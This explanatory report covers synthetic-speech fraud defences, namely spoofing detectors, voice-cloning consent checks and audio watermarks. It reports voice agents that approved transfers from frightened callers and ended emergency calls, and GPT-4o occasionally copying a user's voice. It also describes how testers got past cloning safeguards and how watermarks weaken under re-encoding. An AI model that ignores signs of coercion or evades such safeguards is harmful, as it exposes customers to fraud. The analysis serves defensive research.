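An ordinary phone line removes the higher frequencies of speech, which contain some traces of synthesis, and compression discards further detail. In ASVspoof 5, compression with a neural codec harmed detection the most, followed by traditional telephone codecs and then the codecs used for higher-quality internet calls.

Audio compression may affect a good detector less than the method used to generate the fake speech. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) presents a system with an equal error rate (EER) of 3.60 per cent on the ASVspoof 5 data. Its EER was between 2.88 and 3.49 per cent for most codecs and rose to 4.48 per cent for the most heavily compressed speech. It varied more by type of fake speech, from 0.48 to 7.74 per cent.

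*Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026) reported much higher errors in a Russian-language test. Even the best detector for each condition had an EER of 13.3 per cent with a codec common on mobile networks, 23.7 per cent with one used on landlines, and 29.2 per cent with added noise. The detector that did best with the mobile codec was close to guessing in noise, with an EER of 44.6 per cent. A bank can't use a different detector for each condition unless it first identifies which condition applies to a call.

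In the VoxENES test, the best detector's equal error rate (EER) fell from 26.7 per cent on untreated clips to 17.4 per cent with loud white noise. Sharma and Wang suggest that noise affects real and synthetic speech differently. But they added noise only to the synthetic clips, so a simpler explanation is that the detector may have identified those clips by the noise itself. On real calls both kinds of speech are noisy, so this result doesn't show that noise would make detection easier there.

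### Speech timing in FEND

Phone lines preserve the pauses between words better than fine acoustic detail. In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) used these pauses to recognise AI systems that answer the phone. They work at Observe.AI, whose voice agents place calls and must identify who or what has answered. In a random sample of 1,000 calls, a person answered 48.1 per cent, voicemail 44.6 per cent, an AI system 6.9 per cent and an automated menu 0.4 per cent.

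They first tried five measurements of the sound itself, and tested whether each also separated two collections of human speech from each other. Four did, so those four could not count as evidence of synthesis. The fifth had an AUC of 0.624, and at a threshold that mislabelled 1 per cent of people as AI, it detected no AI speech.

Timing separated AI systems from people far better, with an AUC of 0.952. A speech recogniser marked when each word began and ended, and a simple statistical model used seven summaries of the pauses and speaking rate in the other speaker's first turn. With the threshold set to mislabel 5 per cent of people as AI, the model detected 77.4 per cent of the AI systems. The AI systems left much shorter gaps than people, who stopped to think or breathe.

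The result is based on 67 AI calls and only 62 of the 481 human calls, because most people answer with little more than "hello", which is too short to measure. The model's performance on the other human calls is unknown. All the AI calls appear to involve a single call-screening product that opens with a script. None involved fraud or a cloned voice, and the AI answered the calls instead of placing them.

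The 0.952 result therefore shows that timing can identify one product, but it may not carry over to full-duplex models, which pause and murmur in conversation. Listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' study also took pauses as a sign of a human speaker, and were misled because the synthetic voices paused too. When Kumar and colleagues combined the timing model with detectors for voicemail and menus, the full system recognised only 16 of 35 AI systems and classified 18 of the other 19 as voicemail. It was much better at the simpler task of distinguishing people from machines of any kind, and mislabelled 7 of 241 people.

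### False alarms in a million calls

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if synthetic fraud is rare. Suppose that a bank receives a million calls, of which 100 are frauds using synthetic speech, and that its detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other calls:

- 100 frauds × 0.95 = 95 true alarms
- 999,900 other calls × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms

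Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about one in 106, are for fraudulent calls. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 10,500 genuine calls.

The next table applies published error rates to the same million calls, on the optimistic assumption that each detector would do as well on the bank's calls as in its own test. Where a source gives only an EER, the table uses it for both kinds of error.

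| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, EER 0.14% | 100 | 1,400 | 6.7% |
| A top entry in ASVspoof 5, EER 3.3% | 97 | 32,997 | 0.3% |
| Timing model of Kumar and colleagues | 77 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Best detector of Sharma and Wang, EER 28.98% | 71 | 289,771 | 0.02% |

A bank could raise the threshold to get fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more frauds. This problem is hard to see in benchmarks because most of their clips are fake. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) studies phone codecs using the ASVspoof 2021 test, in which 163,114 of 181,566 recordings (90 per cent) are synthetic, compared with 0.01 per cent in the example.

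Checking a call continuously can increase false alarms. If a detector examined a five-minute call in four-second clips and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them independently, 53 per cent of genuine calls would contain at least one false alarm. Errors within a call are not independent, and a sensible system would combine evidence across clips before raising an alarm, but the false alarm rate per clip still can't be used as the rate per call.

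The detector is more useful when the bank applies it only to riskier calls. Suppose 10,000 of the million callers ask to pay a new recipient, and 80 of the 100 frauds are among them. The same detector would raise 76 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 43 per cent of the alarms would be frauds. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the bank does next. An extra security question takes a minute, while a frozen account can leave someone unable to pay rent. Some genuine customers also use synthetic voices, such as disabled people who speak through a device.

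### Speech models as call-takers

A speech-native model receives the sound of a caller's voice and not only a transcript, so a bank using one to answer its phones might hope it would detect something wrong with the voice. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with four production systems. In each of three scenarios, the caller's words suggested one action and the tone of voice suggested another. GPT‑5.5 wrote the caller's lines after a fixed opening, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech.

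In the banking scenario, the system played a fraud-prevention agent checking a transfer of $8,400. The caller confirmed the transfer either calmly or in a frightened voice, which can mean someone is forcing the customer to pay. The right response to the frightened caller was to pass the case to a staff member. Bartelds and colleagues ran each version five times, and repeated the test with an instruction not to approve the transfer on the words alone if the caller sounded under pressure.

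| System | Frightened caller approved, normal instructions | Frightened caller referred to staff, added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Realtime 2 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Under normal instructions, all four systems also approved every calm caller. Five runs per system is a very small sample, since a system that approved only 55 per cent of frightened callers would still approve five in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The combined results are stronger evidence, because the four systems approved frightened callers in 19 of 20 runs and behaved similarly in the other scenarios. Every system ended an emergency callback when a crying caller said that nothing was wrong, and every system signed up a sarcastic volunteer.

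Three of the systems could detect the emotion but didn't use it when deciding what to do. When asked directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, they said yes far more often for the emotional recordings than for the neutral ones. The added instruction made a large difference to the transfers but almost none to the emergency calls, where only one run out of 20 kept the line open. A milder instruction, to pay attention to how the customer sounded, led GPT Realtime 2 to refer three of five frightened callers to staff, but also three of five calm ones, so it had become more cautious with both groups without getting better at telling them apart.

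The experiment does not measure resistance to spoofing. The frightened caller was meant to be the real customer, so a perfect voice check would have accepted them. The systems had no stored voice to compare with the caller's, and nobody asked them to look for synthetic speech. All the callers' voices were synthetic, but the task required treating them as customers, so the approvals don't count as failures to detect a fake.

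A model with access to a caller's voice may not act on what the sound reveals, so a bank would have to connect any voice check or spoofing detector to the decision explicitly. The tests of age and accent are more relevant to identity, because the words also changed the systems' estimates of who was speaking. When adult voices read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs, despite instructions to judge by the voice. Human listeners gave the same voices median ages of 40 to 85. The scripts were extreme, but the results raise the possibility that a caller's story could influence a model's impression of the caller.

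Newer models may do better. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) introduces VoxParity, which tests whether the sound of a call affects a voice agent's actions beyond what the words explain. Gemini 3.7 Flash did respond to the sound, and the effect held with a second speech generator and with human recordings. The findings on emotion are less certain because nearly all the emotion test calls used one synthetic voice. VoxParity's developers say that an agent that acts on what it hears needs to pass the test, but that passing is not sufficient for safe use.

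## Limits on whose voice a service will produce

A company that runs a speech model on its own servers can restrict which voices the model produces. OpenAI trains its models to use preset voices, checks the voice while the model is speaking, and requires a recorded statement of consent before cloning anyone's voice. Many voice-cloning companies ask for much less, and someone who downloads a model can ignore all of these controls.

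### Training on preset voices

When OpenAI released GPT‑4o's speech in 2024, it allowed only preset voices that it had created with voice actors. It trained the model on examples in which the system message, which holds the developer's instructions, included a sample of the chosen voice, and every reply treated as correct used that voice.

The preset voice therefore works much like any other voice prompt, though ChatGPT users can't replace the sample. This kind of training teaches the model which voice to copy without removing its ability to copy voices.

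A conversation also contains the user's voice. During testing, GPT‑4o occasionally replied in a voice that resembled the user's without being asked. OpenAI called this rare but gave no rate and didn't describe what triggered it. The model probably had two voices in its context and sometimes continued the wrong one. Training can make that very unlikely, but a model that samples its tokens at random will still occasionally do unlikely things over millions of conversations.

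Copying the voice in a model's input is riskier when that voice belongs to someone other than the user. OpenAI's example of misuse is a person who uploads a clip of a speaker and asks GPT‑4o to give a speech in that speaker's voice. Hearing an assistant reply in your own voice is unsettling, but it doesn't defraud anyone.

### GPT‑4o's output classifier

As a second control, OpenAI built a separate program, an output classifier, that compares GPT‑4o's voice with the chosen preset while the model generates audio. If the voices don't match, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation.

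Checking a model's output against its preset voice is easier than detecting synthetic speech on a bank's phone line. The classifier receives clean audio directly from the model and compares it with one known voice, so it doesn't need to identify whose voice the model has copied. A clone would have to sound like the preset voice to get past the classifier, so a more faithful imitation should be easier to catch, unless the person being imitated happens to sound like the preset.

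OpenAI reported the classifier's performance as recall and precision:

recall = wrong voices caught ÷ all wrong voices

precision = wrong voices caught ÷ all alarms

The classifier caught every wrong voice in the test, both in English and in other languages (recall of 1.0). Its precision was 0.96 in English, or one false alarm for every 24 correct detections, and 0.95 in other languages.

These figures come from OpenAI's internal test set, which included clips in other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from its input, and various human recordings. Some of these are probably easy to detect, since a different preset voice or an unrelated person may sound nothing like the chosen voice. OpenAI also limited its result to "meaningful deviations" without defining them, so it is unclear how the test treated a voice that had only partly drifted from the chosen one.

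The size of the test set matters too, and OpenAI didn't publish it. When a classifier catches all *n* examples, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. That is 3 per cent for 100 examples and 0.3 per cent for 1,000.

Precision depends on how many conversations in the test contained a wrong voice. The table shows how often the classifier would wrongly flag a normal conversation if it had the reported English scores on different mixtures:

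| Share of test conversations with a wrong voice | Normal conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million normal conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37.5% | 375,000 |
| 50% | 4.2% | 41,700 |
| 10% | 0.46% | 4,600 |
| 1% | 0.04% | 420 |

The top row is implausible for a product that people use every day, but the other three still differ by a factor of about 100. Because the fault is rare, most alarms in everyday use are probably false. If 10 conversations in a million contained a wrong voice, there would be 42 false alarms for every real one, even at the lowest rate in the table.

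Each false alarm cuts off a user who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI didn't explain why it ends the conversation instead of generating the reply again. One possible reason is that the user may already have heard some of the audio in the wrong voice. That audio would also be part of the context that the model continues, so the voice could return.

OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more conversations than necessary when people spoke languages other than English. The system's precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. If the two tests contained the same mixture of cases, it raised about a quarter more false alarms for each correct one in the other languages.

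Real calls may also differ from the test conditions. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that poor-quality input, background noise, echoes and interruptions weakened GPT‑4o's safety behaviour in general. It did not report separate results for the voice classifier under those conditions.

### What OpenAI found when it tested GPT‑Live

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT‑Live's handling of voice cloning and impersonation had been "policy-compliant by default" during red teaming, where testers try to make a model break its rules. The testers worked without system-level safeguards such as output classifiers, and they started before the model had any safety training. After the early results, OpenAI concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm.

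If GPT‑Live keeps to its assigned voice without safety training or a classifier, that is an improvement on GPT‑4o. But OpenAI didn't publish how often it does so, how many testers and attempts there were, or an example of what the testers tried. A fault as rare as GPT‑4o's could easily fail to appear in a few hundred conversations.

The scores OpenAI did publish cover eight kinds of content, and none of them concerns copied voices. The closest is illicit behaviour, where GPT‑Live‑1 scored 0.97 on both of OpenAI's tests, compared with 0.74 and 0.63 for the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly or seemed likely to, so the scores don't measure performance in ordinary use. They also don't show how the model handles fraud, because OpenAI doesn't break the category down.

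The released system checks what the user says and what the model generates during the conversation. According to OpenAI, it can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. It is unclear whether these checks still include a comparison with the preset voice.

The red teaming took place before GPT‑Live's release to outside developers, who have more choice of voice than ChatGPT users do. Approved customers can now have GPT‑Live speak in a voice cloned from a recording, with consent as the main control.

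### Consent recordings

To clone a voice through OpenAI, a customer must supply two recordings. One is a consent recording, in which the speaker reads a set phrase stating that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI using it to create a synthetic voice model. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. It must contain at least five seconds of speech, and OpenAI recommends a sample of at least 10 seconds for GPT‑Live.

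The system rejects the consent recording if the speaker departs from the script, and it rejects the sample if the voice doesn't match the one in the consent recording. Without the second check, a customer could read the script themselves and then submit a recording of somebody else.

The consent phrase is always the same in a given language, so a correct reading doesn't show that the recording is recent. One consent recording can also support several voices, so an actor can try different samples. The wording covers OpenAI's creation of the voice model, but not who the customer is or what the voice will be used to say. An actor who cares about either would need a separate contract with the customer.

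OpenAI offers the phrase in 16 languages. Requiring a spoken phrase also excludes people who can no longer read one aloud.

Only approved customers can submit recordings. OpenAI directs interested companies to its sales team, without listing the criteria for approval, and allows each organisation up to 20 cloned voices. Approval may be a stronger barrier to fraud than the phrase, because an impersonator would have to deal with OpenAI as a business customer and would leave records that investigators could follow. However, it also keeps out individuals and small developers with legitimate uses.

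OpenAI gives no error rates for its voice match, so outsiders can't tell how often it accepts the wrong speaker or rejects the right one.

### Voices made from a description

Any developer who builds OpenAI's models into their own software through its API can create a GPT‑Live voice from a written description, specifying qualities such as accent, apparent age, pitch, hoarseness and pace. This requires no approval or recording. Creating a voice is free, and each organisation can have up to 100.

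OpenAI forbids children's voices and tells customers not to request an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. A customer could still describe someone's voice without naming them, but a description specifies a voice only roughly. *Alania-2*, a Turkish text-to-speech system, produced the requested gender for 30 of 32 descriptions. A model that sometimes gets the gender wrong is unlikely to reproduce a particular person's voice closely enough to convince their family.

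Different descriptions can also produce nearly the same voice. The Alania‑2 developers used another model to create voices from 5,000 descriptions and kept 2,752 after discarding near-duplicates. OpenAI warns that its generated voices may not be unique. An invented voice could therefore resemble a real person's by accident, though someone planning a fraud could not rely on this.

Consent is unnecessary when a voice isn't copied from anyone, so the lighter rules for such voices make sense as protection against imitation. They do little to stop a caller who falsely claims to work for a bank, because the caller can create a suitable voice from a written description.

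OpenAI relies on controls over content and conduct to prevent role-playing fraud. Its usage policies prohibit deception. In its Realtime API, which developers use to access its other live speech models, OpenAI runs classifiers that can halt a session if they detect harmful content. Developers must also tell people that they are talking to an AI unless that is already obvious. However, a classifier may have difficulty detecting a fraudulent call, because a real bank may also ask someone to confirm an account number.

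### What other cloning services require

The main source on most cloning companies' safeguards is a March 2025 assessment by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, which examined products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The researchers easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with each of those four products, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

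Claburn, writing for The Register, identifies the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. NBC Miami describes the other two. The table compares all six with what OpenAI and the Alania‑2 developers say about their own services:

| Service | What it requires before cloning a voice | Source |
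|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | approved customer, set consent phrase, matching sample | OpenAI |
| Alania‑2, professional clone | declaration of consent, live reading of a random sentence, matching voice | *Alania-2* |
| Alania‑2, instant clone | declaration of consent | *Alania-2* |
| Descript, 2025 | recorded consent statement | NBC Miami |
| Resemble AI, 2025 | audio recorded in real time | NBC Miami |
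| ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, 2025 | declaration of the right to clone | Claburn |

A declaration may help in a later lawsuit, but it can't stop a person who is willing to lie. Resemble AI's requirement was technical, yet the Consumer Reports researchers got past it easily. NBC Miami describes Descript's consent statement as somewhat effective, because it is hard to fake without help from another cloning service. How well one company's consent check works therefore depends partly on how careful its competitors are.

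Four of the six services (Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript) also asked customers only for a name and an email address, and they charged nothing to create a clone. ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble AI charged $1. A payment can help investigators trace a user, but charges this small won't deter anyone who hopes to steal thousands of dollars.

The assessment is more than a year and a half old, and the companies may have changed their procedures since. For one of them, Speechify, the best evidence is a complaint that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed in July with the FTC and state attorneys general. UCLA law students helped prepare it and tested both free and paid accounts. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) describes a script-reading step in addition to the tick box, but alleges that neither step verified consent. The testers say they cloned the voices of a private person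 and a public figure who had not licensed theirs. They also say that Speechify generated messages based on known scams, which suggests that it had no effective check on content. These are allegations by an advocacy group that wants regulators to act, and neither the FTC nor a court has ruled on them.

Under its "no-go voices" policy, ElevenLabs tries to detect and block clones of particular public figures. GPT‑4o's classifier instead allows a few approved voices and blocks all others. ElevenLabs can't do that because it sells voice cloning, and its customers constantly bring new voices. A list of blocked voices can protect public figures, but it can't include every private person whose voice might be faked in a distress call to their parents.

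In April 2026, Senator Margaret Wood Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo and other companies about their safeguards. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, she asks how many attempts there were to clone a no-go voice, how many the company stopped in time, and what it estimates the success rate to be. She also asks how ElevenLabs enforces its ban on cloning children's voices. Without figures like these, outsiders can't tell how well a policy works.

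### Two kinds of clone in Alania‑2

*Alania-2* is unusually open about the weaknesses of its service's controls. The service offers an instant clone, made from 3 to 30 seconds of audio, and a professional clone, which requires further training on one to five minutes of speech.

To get a professional clone, the speaker must read a random sentence aloud in a web browser. The sentence is one of about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. A speech recogniser checks the words, and the voice must match the uploaded recordings with a speaker similarity of at least 0.45. Because nobody knows the sentence in advance, an old recording won't work, so this check is better evidence that the speaker is present than a fixed phrase like OpenAI's.

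The developers tested the threshold on recordings of 13 people. It wrongly accepted about 11 of 2,460 comparisons between different speakers, or 0.45 per cent. They also report that it rejects 0.5 per cent of genuine readings. That figure must be an estimate, not a count, because they had only 84 same-speaker comparisons, and a single rejection would have been 1.2 per cent.

These error rates apply to human impostors speaking in their own voices. The developers give no rate for synthetic readings, which are harder to reject. Their own instant clones typically score above 0.55 against the real speaker, well over the threshold. They therefore stop their service from generating any sentence that a speaker is currently supposed to read, but they cannot stop other companies' software from doing so.

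Instant clones have no such check. The user declares that the speaker has agreed, and the company keeps a record of the declaration. The developers acknowledge that this declaration is the only safeguard against misuse. They have no specific policy on public figures and plan to add live verification later.

The developers apply the stricter check to professional clones because these clones reproduce a voice so closely. In one comparison, professional clones had a similarity of 0.77 to the original voice, against 0.65 for instant clones. But an impersonator is more likely to have a few seconds of the target's speech than several minutes, and a few seconds is enough for an instant clone. Requiring live verification for instant clones would slow the process and exclude users who have the speaker's permission but can't get them to a microphone.

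### Downloaded weights

The controls on hosted services depend on a company running the model for the user. GPT‑4o's classifier is a separate program that OpenAI runs, and a consent check is a step in creating a voice on a company's website. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run, gets neither unless they choose to add them. The effect of training on a preset voice stays in the weights, but further training can undo it. PersonaPlex, for example, is a version of Moshi that was trained further to add voice cloning.

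Alania‑2's development shows how independently another company can use a released model. Its developers created most of their training data with VoxCPM2, a publicly available voice-cloning model. They generated more than 16,000 hours of speech, which would take a single graphics processor a little over eight days at the speed they report. They made about three-quarters of the clips by having the model continue a reference recording. The voices were invented, so no one's consent was needed. But VoxCPM2 would have worked the same way with recordings of real people, and VoxCPM2's developers didn't have to approve any of the voices. The Alania‑2 team can still enforce its own rules on cloning because it has not released its model's weights.

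Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, acknowledged to Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but argued that it is still worth pressing American companies to do better. The strongest point in her favour is that a website that clones a voice for a few dollars requires no technical skill. The magician who faked President Biden's voice in 2024 used a commercial service. Stricter checks would make that kind of misuse harder, but would do less to stop an organised group that expects to steal millions and can pay someone to run a model.

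A hosted service can also act after it discovers misuse. OpenAI can withdraw a cloned voice or close an account, which stops the customer from making new recordings with that voice through the service. The developer of an open-weight model can forbid impersonation in the licence, but it usually can't see who is using the model and can't recall copies already downloaded.

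## Watermarks and provenance checks for generated speech

A company that generates speech on its own servers can add a watermark before anyone hears the audio. People can't hear this signal, but a matching detector can find it. OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs now watermark at least some of the speech they generate, and all three let the public upload a recording to check for their watermark. Finding one is good evidence that the company's tools produced at least part of the recording, but not finding one proves very little. These public tools also can't check a caller's voice during a conversation.

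Images can also carry signed metadata about their origin, though converting or sharing the file often removes it. For audio, OpenAI's checking service looks only for a watermark, according to the company's *Content provenance*.

### Waveform watermarks and token watermarks

A developer can add a watermark to the finished waveform. Typically, one neural network adds the watermark and another detects it. Developers train the two together and distort the watermarked audio before detection, so that the networks learn a watermark that survives compression and noise. This method works on speech from any generator because it needs only the finished audio.

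Google DeepMind's SynthID adds a watermark to the audio waveform. Google DeepMind says the software first converts the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how its frequencies change over time. ElevenLabs also uses SynthID, and its *Audio detector* describes patterns hidden at frequencies that the existing sound masks.

The software adds a token watermark earlier, while the model is generating audio codec tokens. A secret key divides the token vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured halves. Before the model selects each token, the software adds a small amount δ to the score of every favoured token, which multiplies the odds of selecting a favoured token by *e*^δ. If the model would otherwise select favoured tokens 50 per cent of the time, a δ of 0.85 raises that to 70 per cent. The addition changes little when one token already has a probability close to 1.

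The detector needs the key but not the model. It counts how many of the recording's *T* tokens are favoured, and compares that number, *g*, with what chance would produce:

*z* = (*g* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

In unmarked speech, each token independently has a 50 per cent chance of being favoured. The expected count of favoured tokens is *T*/2 and its standard deviation is √(*T*/4), so *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the actual count exceeds the expected one. If 350 of 500 tokens (70 per cent) are favoured, *z* is 100/11.18, or about 8.9. The probability of a count at least that high in unmarked speech is less than one in a billion billion.

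### Recovering the tokens from sound

A watermark detector can recover the tokens of a text model almost exactly. In *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) converted a language model's tokens into text and back, and 99.5 per cent were unchanged. For an image model, the figure was 66 per cent.

Speech has the same problem as images. A recording contains sound and no tokens, so the detector has to run the codec's encoder to get them back, and the encoder often picks different ones. Suppose that it replaces 40 per cent of the 500 tokens at random. Of the 60 per cent that survive, 70 per cent are favoured, and of the replacements, half are:

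0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%

The count of favoured tokens falls from 350 to 310, and *z* falls from 8.9 to about 5.4. A *z* that high would still occur by chance only about once in 20 million attempts, so the watermark is weaker but still easy to find.

Moshi's codec, Mimi, loses more tokens than that. Lee and colleagues encoded 20 hours of audiobook recordings, decoded them and encoded them again. Re-encoding reproduced 72 per cent of the tokens in the first codebook, 39 per cent in the second, about 25 per cent in the third and fourth, and 17 to 21 per cent in the rest. Residual quantisation probably explains the decline, since a change in one codebook alters what all the later ones encode.

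Longer recordings make up for some of the loss. If a developer watermarks four of Moshi's eight codebooks, each second of speech contains 50 watermarked tokens. With the same 70 per cent share and 40 per cent loss, the scores are:

| Length of speech | Watermarked tokens | *z* from the original tokens | *z* after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 seconds | 150 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
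| 10 seconds | 500 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| 30 seconds | 1,500 | 15.5 | 9.3 |

With a threshold of 2.3, the detector would wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked recordings. Raising the threshold to about 4.8 would reduce that to one in a million. At the higher threshold, the detector would usually find the watermark in the ten-second clip after re-encoding but miss it in the three-second one.

### Redwing

Lee and colleagues based their watermark, Redwing, on the observation that Mimi mostly replaces a token with one of a few others that sound similar. They counted these replacements in the audiobook recordings and used the counts to assign each token a value, so that tokens that often replace each other have similar values.

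The values come from a network in which a link of weight *W*(*i*, *j*) joins tokens *i* and *j* according to how often either replaced the other. For any pattern of values φ of a fixed overall size, the roughness is:

λ = ½ Σ *W*(*i*, *j*) (φ(*i*) − φ(*j*))²

A pattern is smooth if strongly linked tokens have nearly equal values. For each codebook, Lee and colleagues kept the 16 smoothest patterns that vary among linked tokens and combined them into one set of values for generating speech and another for detection.

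During generation, a secret key supplies a sign, *b*, for each token, either +1 or −1. When the sign is positive, the software favours tokens with high values, and when it is negative, tokens with low values. The detector looks up the detection value, *h*, of each recovered token and tests whether the values follow the signs:

*Z* = Σ *b h* / √(Σ *h*²)

Like *z*, this score averages 0 in unmarked speech, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the sign is positive and re-encoding replaces a token worth 0.9 with a similar-sounding one worth 0.8. The replacement still adds 0.8 to the sum. If the favoured half were chosen at random, the replacement would be favoured only half the time.

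Lee and colleagues tested Redwing on Moshi's answers to 600 spoken questions. They compared it with KGW, a standard watermark that favours a fixed quarter of the vocabulary, and kept Redwing's effect on Moshi's token probabilities no larger than KGW's. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 1 per cent of a separate set of unmarked answers.

At that rate, the detector found Redwing in 95 per cent of the answers and KGW in 78 per cent. After eight rounds of encoding and decoding with Mimi, it found Redwing in 80.7 per cent and KGW in 8.3 per cent. The method also worked on two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice3 and MOSS‑TTS, with detection rates of 98 and 100 per cent before any further processing.

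On unprocessed audio, the detector missed Redwing in 31 answers, of which 29 lasted no more than four seconds and none lasted longer than eight. Many turns in a phone conversation are shorter than four seconds, although a detector could combine several turns by the same speaker.

Watermarking had a small effect on speech quality. A program that predicts listeners' ratings of naturalness on a five-point scale gave Moshi 3.15 without a watermark, 3.05 with Redwing and 3.06 with KGW. The score for CosyVoice3 did not change, and the score for MOSS‑TTS fell from 2.85 to 2.73. No people rated the speech. The scores exclude answers in which Moshi produced no words, which fell from 15.3 to 7.5 per cent of answers with Redwing. The watermark therefore seems to have affected the content of Moshi's answers as well as their sound.

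### Compression, phone lines and echoes

Speech rarely reaches a listener exactly as the model generated it. Voice calls, video meetings and online platforms routinely compress it and remove noise, as *CRAW* (2026) points out in presenting a waveform watermark built to survive such processing. Lee and colleagues tested several kinds of ordinary handling on Moshi's speech. The table compares their token watermark and KGW with two waveform watermarks, CRAW and AudioSeal, again with thresholds set to flag at most 1 per cent of unmarked answers:

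| Handling | Redwing | KGW | CRAW | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 compression, eight times | 94% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| AAC compression, eight times | 94% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus compression, eight times | 91% | 58% | 99% | 76% |
| Loss of frequencies above 3.5 kHz | 95% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Landline-style coding (μ-law) | 95% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
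| Echo, as in a room | 94% | 73% | 100% | 100% |

Under everyday compression, waveform watermarks do at least as well as Redwing, except for AudioSeal under repeated compression with Opus, a codec often used for internet calls. Lee and colleagues suggest that a system could embed both types of watermark, because their weaknesses differ, but they did not test the combination.

These results are encouraging for phone calls, but the tests didn't use real calls. A landline both cuts the high frequencies and applies its own coding, while these tests applied one change at a time. Recording a loudspeaker with a phone adds distortion from the loudspeaker and the microphone as well as room echo, so the echo test covers only part of the effect of re-recording.

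Making a watermark more durable can make the speech sound worse. CRAW lowered the predicted naturalness of all three models by more than 0.2, about twice Redwing's effect on Moshi. It may be possible to reduce this tradeoff. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) trained a waveform watermark on speech that had passed through neural codecs, including Mimi. The watermark held up well against codecs it was not trained on, with a limited effect on quality.

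False positives need separate testing on human speech. AudioSeal's detector flagged only 0.7 per cent of Moshi's unmarked answers but 4.3 per cent of 1,000 human recordings, at the same threshold. After eight rounds of Opus compression, it flagged 7 per cent of the human recordings. Redwing's detector flagged 0.5 per cent of the human recordings before Opus compression and 0.6 per cent after it.

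Calculated error rates can also be badly wrong. At a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector for the token watermark in *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) flagged almost all of Moshi's unmarked answers. Lee and colleagues therefore left the watermark out of their comparison, and the watermark's developers confirmed the problem. *VoxWatermark* (2026) argues that the field has lacked a systematic public test of detectors, especially when the tester doesn't know which watermark to expect.

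### SynthID at OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs

OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026. On July 31 it extended the watermark to "supported audio" from ChatGPT and its API, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The supported audio includes GPT‑Live's speech. OpenAI also warns that some of the content it generates has no detectable signal.

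Anyone can upload a single file to OpenAI's public checker. Businesses can use an API that accepts up to 60 seconds of audio at a time and reports whether it detected a watermark, and sometimes which model made the audio and when. To check a ten-minute call, a business would have to cut the recording into at least ten pieces.

Google has watermarked AI-generated music since 2023. It also watermarks the synthetic speech from its translation model, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, according to PPC Land. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that Google had watermarked the equivalent of 60,000 years of audio by May 2026. Google opened SynthID Detector to everyone in October, after more than a year of testing with journalists and researchers. The detector highlights the parts of a recording that contain a watermark.

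| Checker | Whose watermarks it finds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's public tool and API | OpenAI |
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao |
| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | ElevenLabs |

Apple will join Google's list soon, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The list does not include ElevenLabs, although Google named the company as a SynthID partner when signing the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content. Google's checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome could not yet read ElevenLabs' watermarks, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*. Google's detector may therefore miss an intact SynthID watermark in an ElevenLabs voice clone.

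As Fletcher explains in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, ElevenLabs first watermarked text-to-speech from free accounts and planned to cover the rest within weeks. Free accounts were the wrong place to start for preventing impersonation. ElevenLabs charged for voice cloning when Consumer Reports tested it in 2025, so an impersonator would probably have had a paid account. Speech from other companies' models on ElevenLabs' platform generally has no watermark.

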